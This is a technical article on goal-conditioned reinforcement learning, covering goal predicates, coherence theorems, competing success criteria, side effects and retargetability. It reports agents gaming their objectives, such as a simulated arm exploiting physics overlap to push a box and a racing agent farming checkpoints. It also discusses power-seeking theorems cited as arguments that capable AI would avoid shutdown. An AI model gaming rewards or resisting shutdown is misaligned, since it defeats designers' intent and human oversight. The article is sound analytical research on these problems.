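# Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning: agents trained to reach specified target states

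## Agents that are told which state to reach

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training one agent to reach many different targets. Reinforcement learning improves a program's behaviour by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule returns a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make higher numbers more likely. In the ordinary form, the scoring rule stays fixed and the program learns one task, such as a single video game. In the goal-conditioned form, somebody names a target at the start of each attempt, the program receives it as an extra input, and the scoring rule checks only for that target. The target may be a complete configuration of the surroundings, one part of it, or a camera image.

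In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated seven-jointed robot arm to push a 5 cm wide box across a table to a commanded point. They drew the box's starting position and the target at random from the same 30 cm square, so the arm could not rely on one memorised push.

The *state* describes the environment at one moment in enough detail to predict what each action will do. Here it consists of the angles and velocities of the arm's joints and the position, rotation and velocity of the box. An *action* is four numbers, three for where the gripper should go next and one for the gap between its fingers. After each action the agent receives a *reward* of 0 if the box is within a set tolerance of the target and −1 otherwise. An *episode* is one attempt of 50 actions.

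A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, g), gives the probability of action a in state s when the commanded goal is g. The *value function* V(s, g) is the expected total reward from following the policy from s onwards, and Q(s, a, g) is the same quantity with the first action fixed as a. A *discount factor* γ, 0.98 for the arm, gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ to the power k. If the next ten rewards are −1 and the box then stays on its target for good, the value is about −9.1. If the box never reaches its target, the sum approaches −50. The value is therefore the negative of a discounted count of the steps spent off target. One neural network, the *critic*, estimates Q, and training pushes a second network, the policy, towards actions with high estimated Q.

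An *observation* is what the agent's sensors deliver at one moment, and it may leave out part of the state. For example, Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the arm's policy positions but no velocities, to make the later move to a physical robot easier. A *history* is the whole sequence of states (or observations) and actions up to a given time.

### Which states count as success

Andrychowicz and colleagues define a set G of goals that the agent can be given. Each goal g in G has a predicate f_g, a function that returns 1 for states that satisfy g and 0 for all others. They also assume a mapping m that takes any state to a goal which that state satisfies, so that f_{m(s)}(s) = 1 for every s. The output m(s) is the *achieved goal*. The reward for an action that leads to state s′ is 0 if s′ satisfies g and −1 otherwise, regardless of the route taken to s′. The formula is −[f_g(s′) = 0], where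 the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false.

The strictest version sets G equal to the set of states S, so f_g(s) = 1 only when s = g, and m returns the state unchanged. A goal for the arm would then have to specify every joint angle and every velocity, along with the state of the box. Most tasks use goals that specify less. The arm's goals are points in three-dimensional space, m(s) is the box's position, and f_g(s) = 1 when that position is within a distance ε of g. The box's rotation and speed don't count, nor does anything about the arm. A box sliding through the target on its way off the table therefore satisfies the goal at that step, just as a box at rest there would.

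Recent papers still use this definition. *ACDC* (2026), on robotic manipulation, uses the same mapping and the same 0 or −1 reward with a tolerance. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on a known projection that extracts the robot's position in navigation tasks and the object's position in manipulation tasks. Chemical and process engineers want something similar when one controller has to serve many setpoints. For this field, the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes the goal in force during an episode from the goal the task originally set. The two may differ, for instance, because of hindsight relabelling, which stores a past attempt as if the state it reached had been its target.

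The definition leaves open what a goal can constrain and what counts as reaching it. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) allows a goal to constrain either one state or several consecutive states, so a goal can depend on a short stretch of history. "Reaching" g can mean arriving once within a time limit, being there at an exact moment, or being there as often as possible. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) proves that these meanings can require different optimal policies.

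### Goals over states and goals over histories

The predicate f_g depends only on the state. This matters because people often describe an agent as maximising a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Whether that description rules out any behaviour depends on what counts as an outcome.

If outcomes are whole histories, any fixed policy maximises some utility function. One such function, U(h, a), equals 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy scores 1 at every step, which is the maximum. The claim that an agent "maximises some utility function" is therefore true of both an arm that pushes boxes and an arm that twitches, and nobody can predict anything from it. The research group AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also concludes that any record of behaviour is consistent with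 some utility function, namely one that ranks that record above all others.

If the table has only two marks, A and B, the box sits on one of them, and at each of two steps the agent either leaves it there or moves it to the other mark. A policy makes four choices, one for each mark at each step, so there are 16 possible policies. By the construction above, each of them maximises some utility function over histories.

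The result is different if utility depends only on the final mark. If A is worth more than B, an optimal agent must finish on A, so its second step must put the box on A from either mark. Its first step can be either move, because it can still reach A afterwards. Four policies meet this condition, and another four are optimal if B is worth more. At the second step, the other eight either leave the box where it is, whichever mark it is on, or always move it to the other mark. They are optimal only if A and B are worth exactly the same, in which case every policy is optimal. The claim that the agent prefers one final mark therefore excludes half of the sixteen possible policies.

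A single run can't refute the claim, because wherever the box ends up, one can say afterwards that the agent preferred that mark. To expose the contradiction, someone has to start the agent from both marks and compare the results, which is easy in a simulator but hard almost everywhere else.

The forum post *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* proves the general version. In its setting, the current state and action determine the next state, the agent acts until a fixed final time, and value depends only on the final state. According to the theorem, some policies are optimal only if all final states have equal value. These are exactly the policies whose choices contradict each other, directly or through a chain, across all the final states.

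The proof works backwards from the final states. A state's worth is the best final value still reachable from it, and a policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to an available state of greatest worth. If an optimal policy can move to either X or Y from two different states at the same time step, and it chooses X from one and Y from the other, then X and Y must have equal worth. The final states that the policy reaches from X and Y must therefore also have equal value. Each such pair of opposing choices gives another equation between final values. Once these equations link every final state, the policy can be optimal only if all final states have the same value.

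If the equations don't force every final state to have the same value, they sort the final states into groups of equal value. The policy's remaining choices between groups contain no cycles, because a cycle would be another contradiction. Ranking the groups by those choices and using each group's rank as its value gives a non-uniform utility function that the policy maximises.

As its title indicates, the theorem is a toy. It involves no uncertainty, and according to the post, the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in. It also requires all rewards before the final time to be zero. If the earlier rewards could be chosen freely, they could be set to reward any policy for whatever it does, and the triviality would return. The arm receives a reward on all 50 steps, so the theorem doesn't cover it as it stands. Still, the arm's designers could not choose each reward to suit the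 behaviour they saw, because a single test, fixed before training, determined all the rewards.

The level of detail in the state description matters just as much. If the state includes a log of every mark the box has visited, a function over final states can again score whole paths. This doesn't work for the arm, because m keeps only the box's position.

A commenter under the post objected that assigning utilities to outcomes at the start assumes most of what needs to be shown, since coherence theorems are usually meant to derive utilities from preferences. The objection seems right for arguments about AI systems in general, because the theorem gives no reason to expect that a system will care about final states. AI Impacts gives a partial reply, which is that an agent that works sometimes for a result and sometimes against it wastes effort, so a process that removes such waste should tend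 to produce a more goal-directed agent, provided the agent had preferences to begin with. But AI Impacts also allows that this pressure may often be too weak to matter. Goal-conditioned training doesn't need the argument, because the designer writes the outcome into the reward.

### The target, the training objective and the trained behaviour

Writing the outcome into the reward does not determine what the trained agent will do. The agent's "goal" can mean at least three different things. The first is the specified target, which consists of g and the test for satisfying it. The second is the training objective, the discounted sum of rewards that the algorithm tries to increase. The third is the outcomes that the trained network's actions bring about across a range of situations. This third sense describes behaviour and does not assume that the agent has wishes.

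For the arm, the reward and the success test differ. Andrychowicz and colleagues counted a push as successful if the box lay within 7 cm of the target at the end of the episode, whereas the reward counted every step. This difference did little harm. But when they tried a *shaped* reward, which depends on the box's distance from the target instead of on a yes-or-no test, training failed on pushing and on their other two tasks, sliding a puck and lifting a box into the air, even though the targets stayed the same. Some agents learnt never to touch the box, since pushing it in the wrong direction lowers the reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that training may have failed because the shaped reward differed from the success test, or because it discouraged exploration.

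The target and the objective can also agree with each other but differ from what the designers intended. The simulator lets solid objects overlap slightly. During training on the pushing task, the agent learnt to press the box into the table so that the contact forces pushed it out onto the target. The predicate returned 1, and the agent received the maximum reward. The researchers then added a penalty on the squared depth of the overlap, which made the reward depend on how the box travelled as well as on f_g.

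The step from objective to trained behaviour is harder to check. Every pushing target in training lay inside the 30 cm square. Suppose one network pushes the box to g wherever g is, while another does so inside the square but pushes the box to the nearest edge when g is outside it. Both would earn the same reward on every training episode, so their training curves would not distinguish them. Colas and colleagues describe a goal as having two meanings, one given by the reward function, which defines what counts as achieving the goal, and one given by the policy, which determines how the agent acts on it. Training links the two meanings only for the targets it covers.

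### Before deep networks

The idea of a target as an input goes back at least to Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993), which presented DG learning, an algorithm for targets that change while the agent is running. Kaelbling's companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, describes the method, which has no reward function. A table holds DG(s, a, g), the expected number of steps from s to g if the agent starts with action a and acts optimally afterwards, and the policy picks the action with the smallest entry. An action's effect in a given state doesn't depend on the target, so one step of experience can update the entries for every g. With these updates, learning to reach changing targets took about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning needed, but the table grows with the square of the number of states.

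*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) ran many small learners, called demons, on one mobile robot, each with its own reward, policy and value function. From 100,000 steps of random spinning, eight demons learnt in parallel to maximise eight different sensor readings, rather than to reach specified states. Each new objective needed a new demon. Universal value functions, introduced in 2015, replaced the separate demons with a single learned function that takes the goal as an input.

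Because the target g is an input, an experimenter can change it without changing the rest of the agent. This makes it possible to study three questions through proofs and experiments. The first is whether these agents are the clearest real case of goals over states, or whether what they optimise also depends on the path they take. The second is how far someone can redirect a trained agent by giving it a new target. The third is how well the agent reaches targets it never trained on.

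## Formal analysis: is reaching a state a goal over states?

The success test for a goal-conditioned agent applies to one state at a time. A training objective has to combine the results from every step into a single number, and designers do this in different ways. Whether the agent's goal is a goal over states depends partly on the method they choose.

### Three meanings of reaching

Modirshanechi and colleagues compare three formulations in which the goal, g, is a complete state. In each, the agent earns rewards only at g, and its score J is the expected discounted sum of those rewards. The formulations differ in which visits to g count and in how much a delay reduces J. P(S_t = g) is the probability that S_t, the state at step t, is g.

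With a *persistent goal*, the agent earns 1 − γ at every step it spends at g, however often it has been there before:

J = (1 − γ) × [P(S_1 = g) + γ P(S_2 = g) + γ² P(S_3 = g) + …]

The factor 1 − γ only sets the scale, so that an agent that stays at g from the first step scores 1. The box-pushing arm's reward of 0 or −1 per step gives an equivalent objective. Over an endless episode, its value is (J − 1)/(1 − γ), which increases whenever J does.

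With *exact timing*, the agent earns 1 if it is at g at step K, and nothing for being there earlier or later:

J = P(S_K = g)

With an *opportunity window*, the agent has K steps and only its first arrival counts. If T is the step at which it first gets to g, then

J = the expected value of γ^(T−1) if T ≤ K, and of 0 otherwise.

If γ = 1, this is the probability of reaching g by step K, so an agent loses nothing by leaving g after reaching it.

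### Jump or bridge

Suppose an agent stands on one bank of a river and g is on the other. If it jumps, it lands at g after one step with probability 0.5, and otherwise it falls somewhere it can never leave. If it takes the bridge, it always reaches g after three steps. Once at g, it can stay there.

Under a persistent goal, the jump scores 0.5, because the agent has a 50% chance of being at g from step 1 onwards. The bridge scores γ², because the agent misses only the first two rewards. Under an opportunity window, the jump again scores 0.5, while the bridge scores γ² if the window lasts at least three steps and 0 if it is shorter. Under exact timing, the scores don't depend on γ. The jump scores 0.5 for any K, and the bridge scores 1 if K is at least 3 and 0 otherwise.

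| Score of jump / bridge | Persistent goal | Opportunity window | Exact timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, K = 2 | 0.5 / 0.81 | 0.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 |
| γ = 0.6, K = 3 | 0.5 / 0.36 | 0.5 / 0.36 | 0.5 / 1 |

Only the agent with a persistent goal should take the bridge when γ = 0.9 and K = 2, and only the agent with exact timing should take it when γ = 0.6 and K = 3. The river, the target and the test for being at g are the same in every cell.

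With only two options, the three formulations can't each make a different one optimal. The proof by Modirshanechi and colleagues uses a slightly richer environment in which they do. The agent starts three walking steps from g. It can jump immediately, with success probability ε₁, or walk one step and then jump, with a somewhat higher success probability ε₂. A failed jump is again final, and K is 2.

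Suppose ε₁ is 0.08, ε₂ is 0.1 and γ is 0.5. Under a persistent goal, walking all the way scores 0.25, jumping at once scores 0.08, and walking a step and then jumping scores 0.05. Under the window, walking all the way arrives too late and scores 0, so jumping at once is best with 0.08. Under exact timing, γ doesn't matter, and walking one step before jumping is best with 0.1. The same pattern holds whenever ε₁ < ε₂ and max(√ε₁, ε₂) < γ < ε₁/ε₂.

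### When the choice makes no difference

The proof shows only that such environments exist. Modirshanechi and colleagues list conditions under which the conflict goes away. With only one step, all three formulations are the same. If the agent doesn't know K, and K follows a geometric distribution, exact timing is identical to a persistent goal. In a deterministic environment, the shortest path to g is optimal both for a persistent goal and for a window of any length. In the river example, those two goals therefore conflict because the jump is risky.

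The window and exact timing share an optimal policy if γ = 1 and the agent can wait at g. That policy maximizes the probability of reaching g within K steps, then stays there. The K = 3 case in the table fails this condition only because γ < 1. With γ = 1, the jump would score 0.5 and the bridge 1 under the window, as they do under exact timing.

A window that never closes has the same optimal policies as the persistent goal, as long as the policies don't depend on time. The proof uses the fact that the persistent score is the product of two factors. The first is the window score, which measures how soon the agent reaches g. The second measures what the agent earns after that, and it is the same for every starting state because the agent always continues from g. A policy that is best from every state maximises both factors.

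Two objectives can share an optimal policy but rank other policies differently. Suppose policy A reaches g in one step and then leaves permanently, while policy B takes three steps and stays. With γ = 0.9 and no time limit, A scores 1 and B scores 0.81 under the window, but A scores only 0.1 and B scores 0.81 under the persistent goal. The best policy under either objective arrives in one step and stays, so the theorem still holds, but training rarely finds that policy. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of writing down an objective by the policy rankings each can express. One of their reasons is that finding an optimal policy is sometimes infeasible, and a training signal is more likely to help if it also ranks imperfect policies correctly.

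The theorem's proof also requires the agent to arrive in the same state every time, but practical goals are usually regions of the state space. Modirshanechi and colleagues list this as a limitation, giving the example of a goal that fixes an agent's location when its state also includes velocity. An agent can enter such a region slowly or at a speed that will carry it straight out again, and the two arrivals differ greatly in the value of what follows.

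Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) observed this problem in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simulated robots on an objective that depends only on the time of first arrival, which amounts to a window without a time limit. With networks of 32 layers, a humanoid reached its target in 100% of episodes, but it lunged at full speed, fell over on arrival and spent almost none of the 1,000 steps there. A robot arm learnt to hit a cube so hard that the cube shot past its target, which gave a success rate of about 90% but almost no time on target. A four-legged robot with the same objective overshot slightly, turned round and came back, and spent more than 800 steps at its target.

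The researchers then counted the robot as having arrived only if it was at the target for k steps in a row. With k = 32, the humanoid slowed down as it approached, kept its balance and stayed for nearly 600 steps, without anything like the risky jump. The two objectives produced different behavior because the target specified only a position, and the humanoid's state includes much more than its position.

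Some researchers now report both quantities. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024), which introduced a widely used set of simulated tasks, measures the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal at least once and the number of steps it spends near the goal. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a humanoid in a maze reached the goal in 8.4% of episodes and spent an average of 3.6 out of 1,000 steps near it. That is about 43 steps for each episode in which it reached the goal. In an easy pushing task, the corresponding figure is around 540.

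### Inspections, flags and clocks

One strict test for a goal over states is whether someone could work out the score from a single inspection, at a time the agent's behaviour doesn't affect. A goal of being in the target state at exactly step K passes, since the inspector only needs to look at step K.

The persistent goal also counts as a goal over states, although it adds up discounted rewards from many steps. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that its score equals the probability of finding the agent at g at a random step, where step t has probability (1 − γ)γ^(t−1). With γ = 0.9, the average value of t is 10. The agent therefore does best by getting to g soon and staying there.

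The opportunity window fails the test. Suppose two agents finish in the same state, away from g, but only one of them passed over g, at step 1. With γ = 1, the window gives that agent 1 and the other 0, even though their final states are identical, because whether an agent has visited g is a fact about its history. Temporal logic, one of the formalisms Subramani and colleagues compare, can express this with its "eventually" operator. It also has other operators, such as "always" and "until".

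A designer can turn the window into a goal over states in two ways. One is to end the episode at g. If nothing can happen after arrival, having visited g and being at g are the same. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues make this assumption when they derive the value function for first arrival. The formula of Modirshanechi and colleagues has the same effect because it sets the discount factor to zero at g, so no later reward counts. This works on paper and in a simulator, but a physical humanoid that has fallen on its target remains there after the episode ends.

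The other way is to add a flag to the state, a bit that switches from 0 to 1 at the first visit and never switches back. The goal is then "the flag is 1". Subramani and colleagues include a general version of this, the *reward machine*, which has a finite number of internal states that change as events occur and determine which reward function applies. A machine with two states, "not yet" and "done", is enough here.

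Including one bit about the past in the state does not bring back the triviality, as including a log of the past would. The bit sorts all histories into two classes, and the target fixes those classes before training starts, so nobody can adjust them afterwards to fit what the agent did. The agent's behaviour can therefore still contradict the claim about the window.

Exact timing also requires the agent to have a clock. On the river bank, an agent with three steps left should take the bridge, and an agent with two steps left should jump, but its surroundings are the same in both cases. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that an agent without a clock can't distinguish states that differ only in the remaining time, and proposes including that time in the agent's input. A window with a finite K needs a clock for the same reason. The persistent goal doesn't, because what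 can happen from a given state doesn't depend on when the agent reaches it.

If the state includes a clock, the exact-timing formulation is also the closest to the toy coherence theorem, which applies to it directly in a deterministic environment. The utility function is 1 at g and 0 everywhere else, so it isn't constant, and a constant function would make every policy optimal.

If a goal over states must ignore the path entirely, discounted objectives don't qualify, because under a persistent goal a four-step route would score 0.73 and a three-step route 0.81. But in all three formulations, the path affects the score only through the time steps at which the agent is at g. Two routes of equal length get equal scores, even if one runs through a flower bed. A general goal over histories could prefer either route, or require particular actions along the way. Most goal-conditioned training therefore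 seems to reward achieving a goal over states, with a preference for achieving it sooner.

### Several criteria in one paper

Andrychowicz and colleagues use two of the three formulations in a single paper without naming either. Besides the robot arm, they trained agents on a bit-flipping puzzle. The state is a string of n zeros and ones, each action flips one of them, and the target is another such string. An episode lasts n steps and succeeds if the agent matches the target at any step, which makes it an opportunity window. For the arm, they check success only at the end of the episode, which is exact timing with K = 50.

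The training objective matches neither test. It gives a reward at every step, and the researchers discount every transition, including the last one of an episode, as if the task continued, which makes the goal persistent. Their simplest rule for hindsight relabelling, which always picks the final state, favours a different kind of goal. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe it as a bias towards final states that fits exact timing.

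These differences are probably small for the arm, because it can leave the box alone once it is in place. They are large in the bit-flipping puzzle, because every action flips a bit, so an agent that has matched the target must break the match at its next step. If the starting string differs from the target in d places, the agent can match the target at step n only if n − d is even. For randomly drawn strings, this is true half the time. A perfect agent would therefore score 100% on the puzzle under the test the researchers used for it, but 50% under the test they used for the arm.

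The experiment is sound, and the paper specifies which test applies where. But a success rate means little to a reader who doesn't know the criterion. Current work on robots also uses different criteria. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots with a reward produced by a video-language model, counts an episode as successful if the condition holds at any timestep, so briefly lifting an object is enough.

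### What a partial target leaves out

The arm's target specifies only the box's position, so the objective places no value on the state of anything else. Suppose a glass stands on the table, and the arm can push the box through the glass in three steps or around it in four. With γ = 0.9, a persistent goal gives 0.81 for the route through the glass and 0.73 for the route around it. The agent should therefore prefer the route that breaks the glass, because it saves a step.

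A target that specifies the complete state would prevent this. If the target state contains an upright glass, breaking the glass makes the target permanently unreachable, and that route scores 0. But such a target prevents only lasting damage, because the agent could still knock the glass over and stand it up again if that were quicker. It also counts every change as damage, so if somebody moves a chair while the arm is working, the arm can't reach its target until the chair is back.

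Complete targets are also hard to learn from. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, compared complete and partial targets on simulated manipulation tasks where official success depends only on the objects. Agents trained to match every variable, including the robot's own joint angles and velocities, succeeded 24.5% of the time on average, while agents trained to match only the variables in the success test succeeded 60.6% of the time. In a maze where the state contains little besides the agent's position, the success rates were almost the same, 47.2% and 47.6%, which supports the explanation that the irrelevant variables made the manipulation tasks harder to learn.

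Their own method takes the choice of variables as another input. A *query* q is a list of zeros and ones, one for each variable. The target is the set of all states that match the reference state g in the variables marked 1, and the agent succeeds if it reaches any of them. Training varies the query, so a user can have the same network put the cube at a certain position or bring the gripper to a certain pose without retraining it. The trained agents succeeded 55.0% of the time on the official tests. Some queries remained difficult, including one that specified the cube's position and orientation together.

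A user of such an agent could add the glass to the query, but only if somebody has thought of it, and the list of things worth protecting is long. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) compares the difficulty to the frame problem, the puzzle in AI of how to describe an action without listing everything it leaves unchanged. Each action can have many effects, and penalising all the bad ones explicitly is impractical.

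This arguably doesn't count against goal-conditioned agents as an example of goals over states, because every practical specification leaves something out. *Be Considerate* (2021) makes this point about reward functions and the goals of symbolic planners. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) adds that hand-written lists of prohibitions are usually incomplete and that more capable systems will be better at finding the gaps.

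The reply correctly answers the question of classification, because a partial target is still a function of the state, one that treats many states as equivalent. If anything, the broken glass supports this classification, since we would expect an agent with such a goal to ignore everything except the box's final position. But the reply offers no reassurance about safety, because the fact that all specifications have gaps doesn't make any of the gaps smaller.

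One proposed remedy also moves the objective away from single states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* penalises shifts in the agent's ability to achieve randomly generated goals. Measuring a shift requires comparing two situations, so the penalty depends on what an action changes.

### Rival candidates

Other systems are also candidates for the clearest example of a goal over states. They can be compared by what they are scored on, whether someone can read and replace the target, and how strongly their behaviour depends on it.

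| System | What earns the score | Can a user read and replace the target? | Does the behaviour follow from the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned agent | Steps at which the state satisfies g | Yes, it is an input | Only tests can show it |
| Agent trained on a game score | Points collected along the way | No | Only tests can show it |
| Board-game player | The result of the final position | No, the rules fix it | Partly, if the program searches ahead |
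| Setpoint controller | Closeness to the setpoint at every moment | Yes | Yes, within the range where analysis applies |
| Classical planner | Whether the goal condition holds at the end | Yes | Yes, if its model is correct |

The agent trained on a game score is the least clear case. Points accumulate along the way, and the agent may find a source of points that has little to do with the outcome the designers intended. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* mentions a racing agent that collected the rewards for passing checkpoints instead of completing the race. Formally, however, this objective differs from a persistent goal only in degree. Both add up rewards over time, and a game that gave points only for standing on one particular square would be a goal-reaching task with a fixed goal. Aiming for a high final score is a goal over histories, even though it can be described as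 aiming for a state, because the scoreboard is a running record of the past.

A board-game player looks like a much clearer example. A chess program gets no reward for intermediate positions, and anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate from the board. But the state must also include counters, much as it includes a flag for the opportunity window, because a player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time or after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The greater weakness of the example is that a chess program has only one objective, so an observer can't change the target and check whether the behaviour changes with it. The opponent also chooses half of the moves, which makes it harder to infer from any one game what the program was trying to bring about.

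A well-understood industrial controller shows the tie between target and behaviour more clearly than a board-game player does. Operators routinely change a setpoint, such as the temperature of a reactor, and the controller's task is to keep the measured value there, which is in effect a persistent goal. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, describe the aim as reaching a target state and maintaining it. They also point out that standard reinforcement learning doesn't by itself provide the tracking without lasting error or the guarantee of stability that control engineers expect.

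A controller is a less clear case in other respects. Engineers often include the cost of energy in the objective, and that cost depends on actions as well as states. The most common type of controller, called PID, bases its output on the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. Its objective concerns states, but its output at any moment depends on its history. A simple controller also has a very limited repertoire, so if the coolant valve jams, it keeps sending signals to the same valve. An agent that reaches the same target by different routes from different starting points gives an observer more reason to explain its behaviour by the target.

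The strongest rival is the classical planner, a program that takes a description of the possible actions and searches for a sequence that leads from the initial state to a goal. *Hierarchical Finite State Controllers for Generalized Planning* (2019) gives the standard definition, in which a plan solves the problem if and only if the goal condition holds in the state after the last action, so success requires no discount, clock or flag. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) lists as a basic assumption of classical planning that a plan either satisfies the goal or doesn't, and treats preferences and goals that extend over time as departures from the basic model.

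A planner's target is also easy to replace, because it is a line in the problem description. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) mentions planners that choose the best set of goals from a given list and others that switch to a new goal while a plan is under way. A planner finds its plan by checking that the plan leads to the goal, so if the description of the actions is correct, nobody has to run the system repeatedly to learn whether it aims at the given target.

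Even so, a planner shares two of the complications of goal-conditioned agents. First, its goal specification is partial. It lists the facts that must hold, and *Goal Alignment* (2023) formally defines any state that includes those facts as a valid goal state. If the only condition is that the agent must be outside, a plan that gets it outside but leaves the front door open is a solution. Second, planners usually minimize the cost of a plan, which depends on the path.

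Risk also creates difficulties for planners. A planner that minimises the expected number of steps would always take the bridge, because an agent that fails the jump never arrives, which makes the expected number infinite. But if every available route carries some risk of permanent failure, they all have an infinite expected number of steps, and the planner can't use this criterion to choose between them. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, point out that the standard theory of planning under uncertainty avoids this problem by requiring that the goal can be reached from every state. Their example of a dead end is an aeroplane that may crash if it flies into a storm. They define three new classes of problem that allow such states, so planners too have more than one definition of doing well at reaching a goal.

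The classical planner is a clearer case of a system with a goal over states than any goal-conditioned agent, both in its objective and in the tie between its target and its behaviour. But its designers build the search for the goal into the program, so it can't show whether *training* produces such systems. A goal-conditioned agent starts as a network with arbitrary weights and gets its behaviour from rewards. Among systems trained this way, its objective is the clearest example of a goal over states, because the reward refers to a stated target that the user can change at will. The trained network may still behave differently from what that objective specifies.

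## Formal analysis: what follows if an agent can be redirected to any target

Suppose a goal-conditioned agent always reaches the target a user names. An observer who doesn't know the target can still predict some of the agent's behaviour. If nine of ten possible targets lie behind the same door, the agent will go through that door for those nine. Several theorems make this kind of prediction precise, and some researchers use them to argue that capable AI systems will tend to avoid shutdown. Critics reply that we can learn little about any actual agent by counting possible goals. Goal-conditioned agents are a good test case for this dispute because users can actually change the goal, which the theorems vary only on paper.

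### Swapping the values of outcomes

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, start from a simplified version of Pac-Man. If the agent goes left, a ghost kills it, and if it goes right, it can eat either an apple or a cherry. The agent's utility function gives each of these three outcomes a number, and the agent picks the outcome with the highest number. The numbers 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the outcomes in six ways.

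| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | The agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry |

The agent survives in four of the six cases. The six assignments form an *orbit*. In general, a decision procedure takes a parameter θ from a set Θ, and the orbit of θ is the set of all elements of Θ obtained by permuting θ's entries. Let A contain only the ghost and B the two fruits, and let f(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in A. The procedure favours B under θ if f(B | θ) > f(A | θ).

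A procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. Swapping the values of the ghost and the apple does this for the Pac-Man agent. So every orbit contains at least as many parameters that favour B as parameters that favour A.

*Multiple retargetability* requires n such permutations for each orbit. Each must turn every A-favouring parameter in the orbit into a B-favouring one that is still in Θ. No two permutations may produce the same parameter, even from different starting parameters. According to the theorem, at least n times as many parameters in every orbit then favour B as favour A.

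The proof works by counting. Suppose k parameters in an orbit favour A. One permutation turns them into k parameters that favour B, all distinct because a permutation never maps two parameters to the same one. The next permutation gives another k, which are all new because duplicates are ruled out. With n permutations, at least n × k parameters in the orbit therefore favour B. For Pac-Man, k and n are both 2. Swapping ghost and apple turns the two ghost rows of the table into the two apple rows, and swapping ghost and cherry turns them into the two cherry rows.

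The proof doesn't require the agent to maximise anything. Turner and Tadepalli's example is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. But the theorem doesn't cover every procedure. Their "stubborn" decision-maker picks the ghost whatever θ is, so no permutation can redirect it to the fruit.

The definition admits some procedures that ignore θ. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random gets a fruit with probability 2/3 under every utility function. No value of θ makes the ghost more likely than a fruit, so the conditions hold trivially. So retargetability from A to B, in this formal sense, doesn't show that an agent responds to its parameter.

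### From training runs to commands

Turner and Tadepalli define retargetability as a property of the training process. In their main application, θ is a reward function, and each new θ means a new training run, so retargetability depends on how good the training algorithm is. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game with very sparse rewards, they consider rewards based on the items the player holds at the end. DQN can't train an agent to leave the first room under any of these rewards, so changing the rewards can't send the agent elsewhere. Go-Explore, an algorithm that records how to get back to places it has found, explores much more of the game, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be far more retargetable. They base this argument on what the algorithms can do and ran no new experiment.

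A goal-conditioned agent is trained once, and the user then redirects it by changing the network's input. The theorem can still apply, because it needs only a function of a parameter and two sets of outcomes. Here the parameter is the commanded goal g, and f(A | g) is the probability that the trained network ends up in A when given g. The following example applies the theorem this way and is not from Turner and Tadepalli.

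An agent stands at a junction with two one-way doors. One cell lies to the left and nine to the right, and a user can command the agent to reach any of the ten. The orbit of each command contains all ten commands. A competent agent reaches every commanded cell, so it goes left only when the user names the left cell. Nine swaps, each exchanging the left cell with a different right-hand cell, turn that command into nine commands that send the agent right. The theorem therefore applies with n = 9, and the agent goes right for nine of the ten goals.

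A weaker agent follows commands to the left cell and to only four of the right-hand cells, and goes left for the other five, so it goes left for six of the ten goals. Only four commands send it right, so no permutation can turn all six left-going commands into right-going ones, and the agent isn't simply retargetable from left to right. It is simply retargetable from right to left, so the theorem implies a tendency to go left, even though the doors, cells and commands are the same for both agents. An agent that goes left whenever it hasn't mastered the commanded cell must master at least six right-hand cells to go right for most goals, and only tests can establish how many it has mastered.

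The door an agent chooses is a poor measure of whether it follows commands, because the choice also depends on what the agent does when it can't follow one. If the weaker agent went right in those cases, it would go right for nine of the ten goals, as the competent agent does, but still reach only half its targets. An agent that always walked to the same right-hand cell would go right for all ten.

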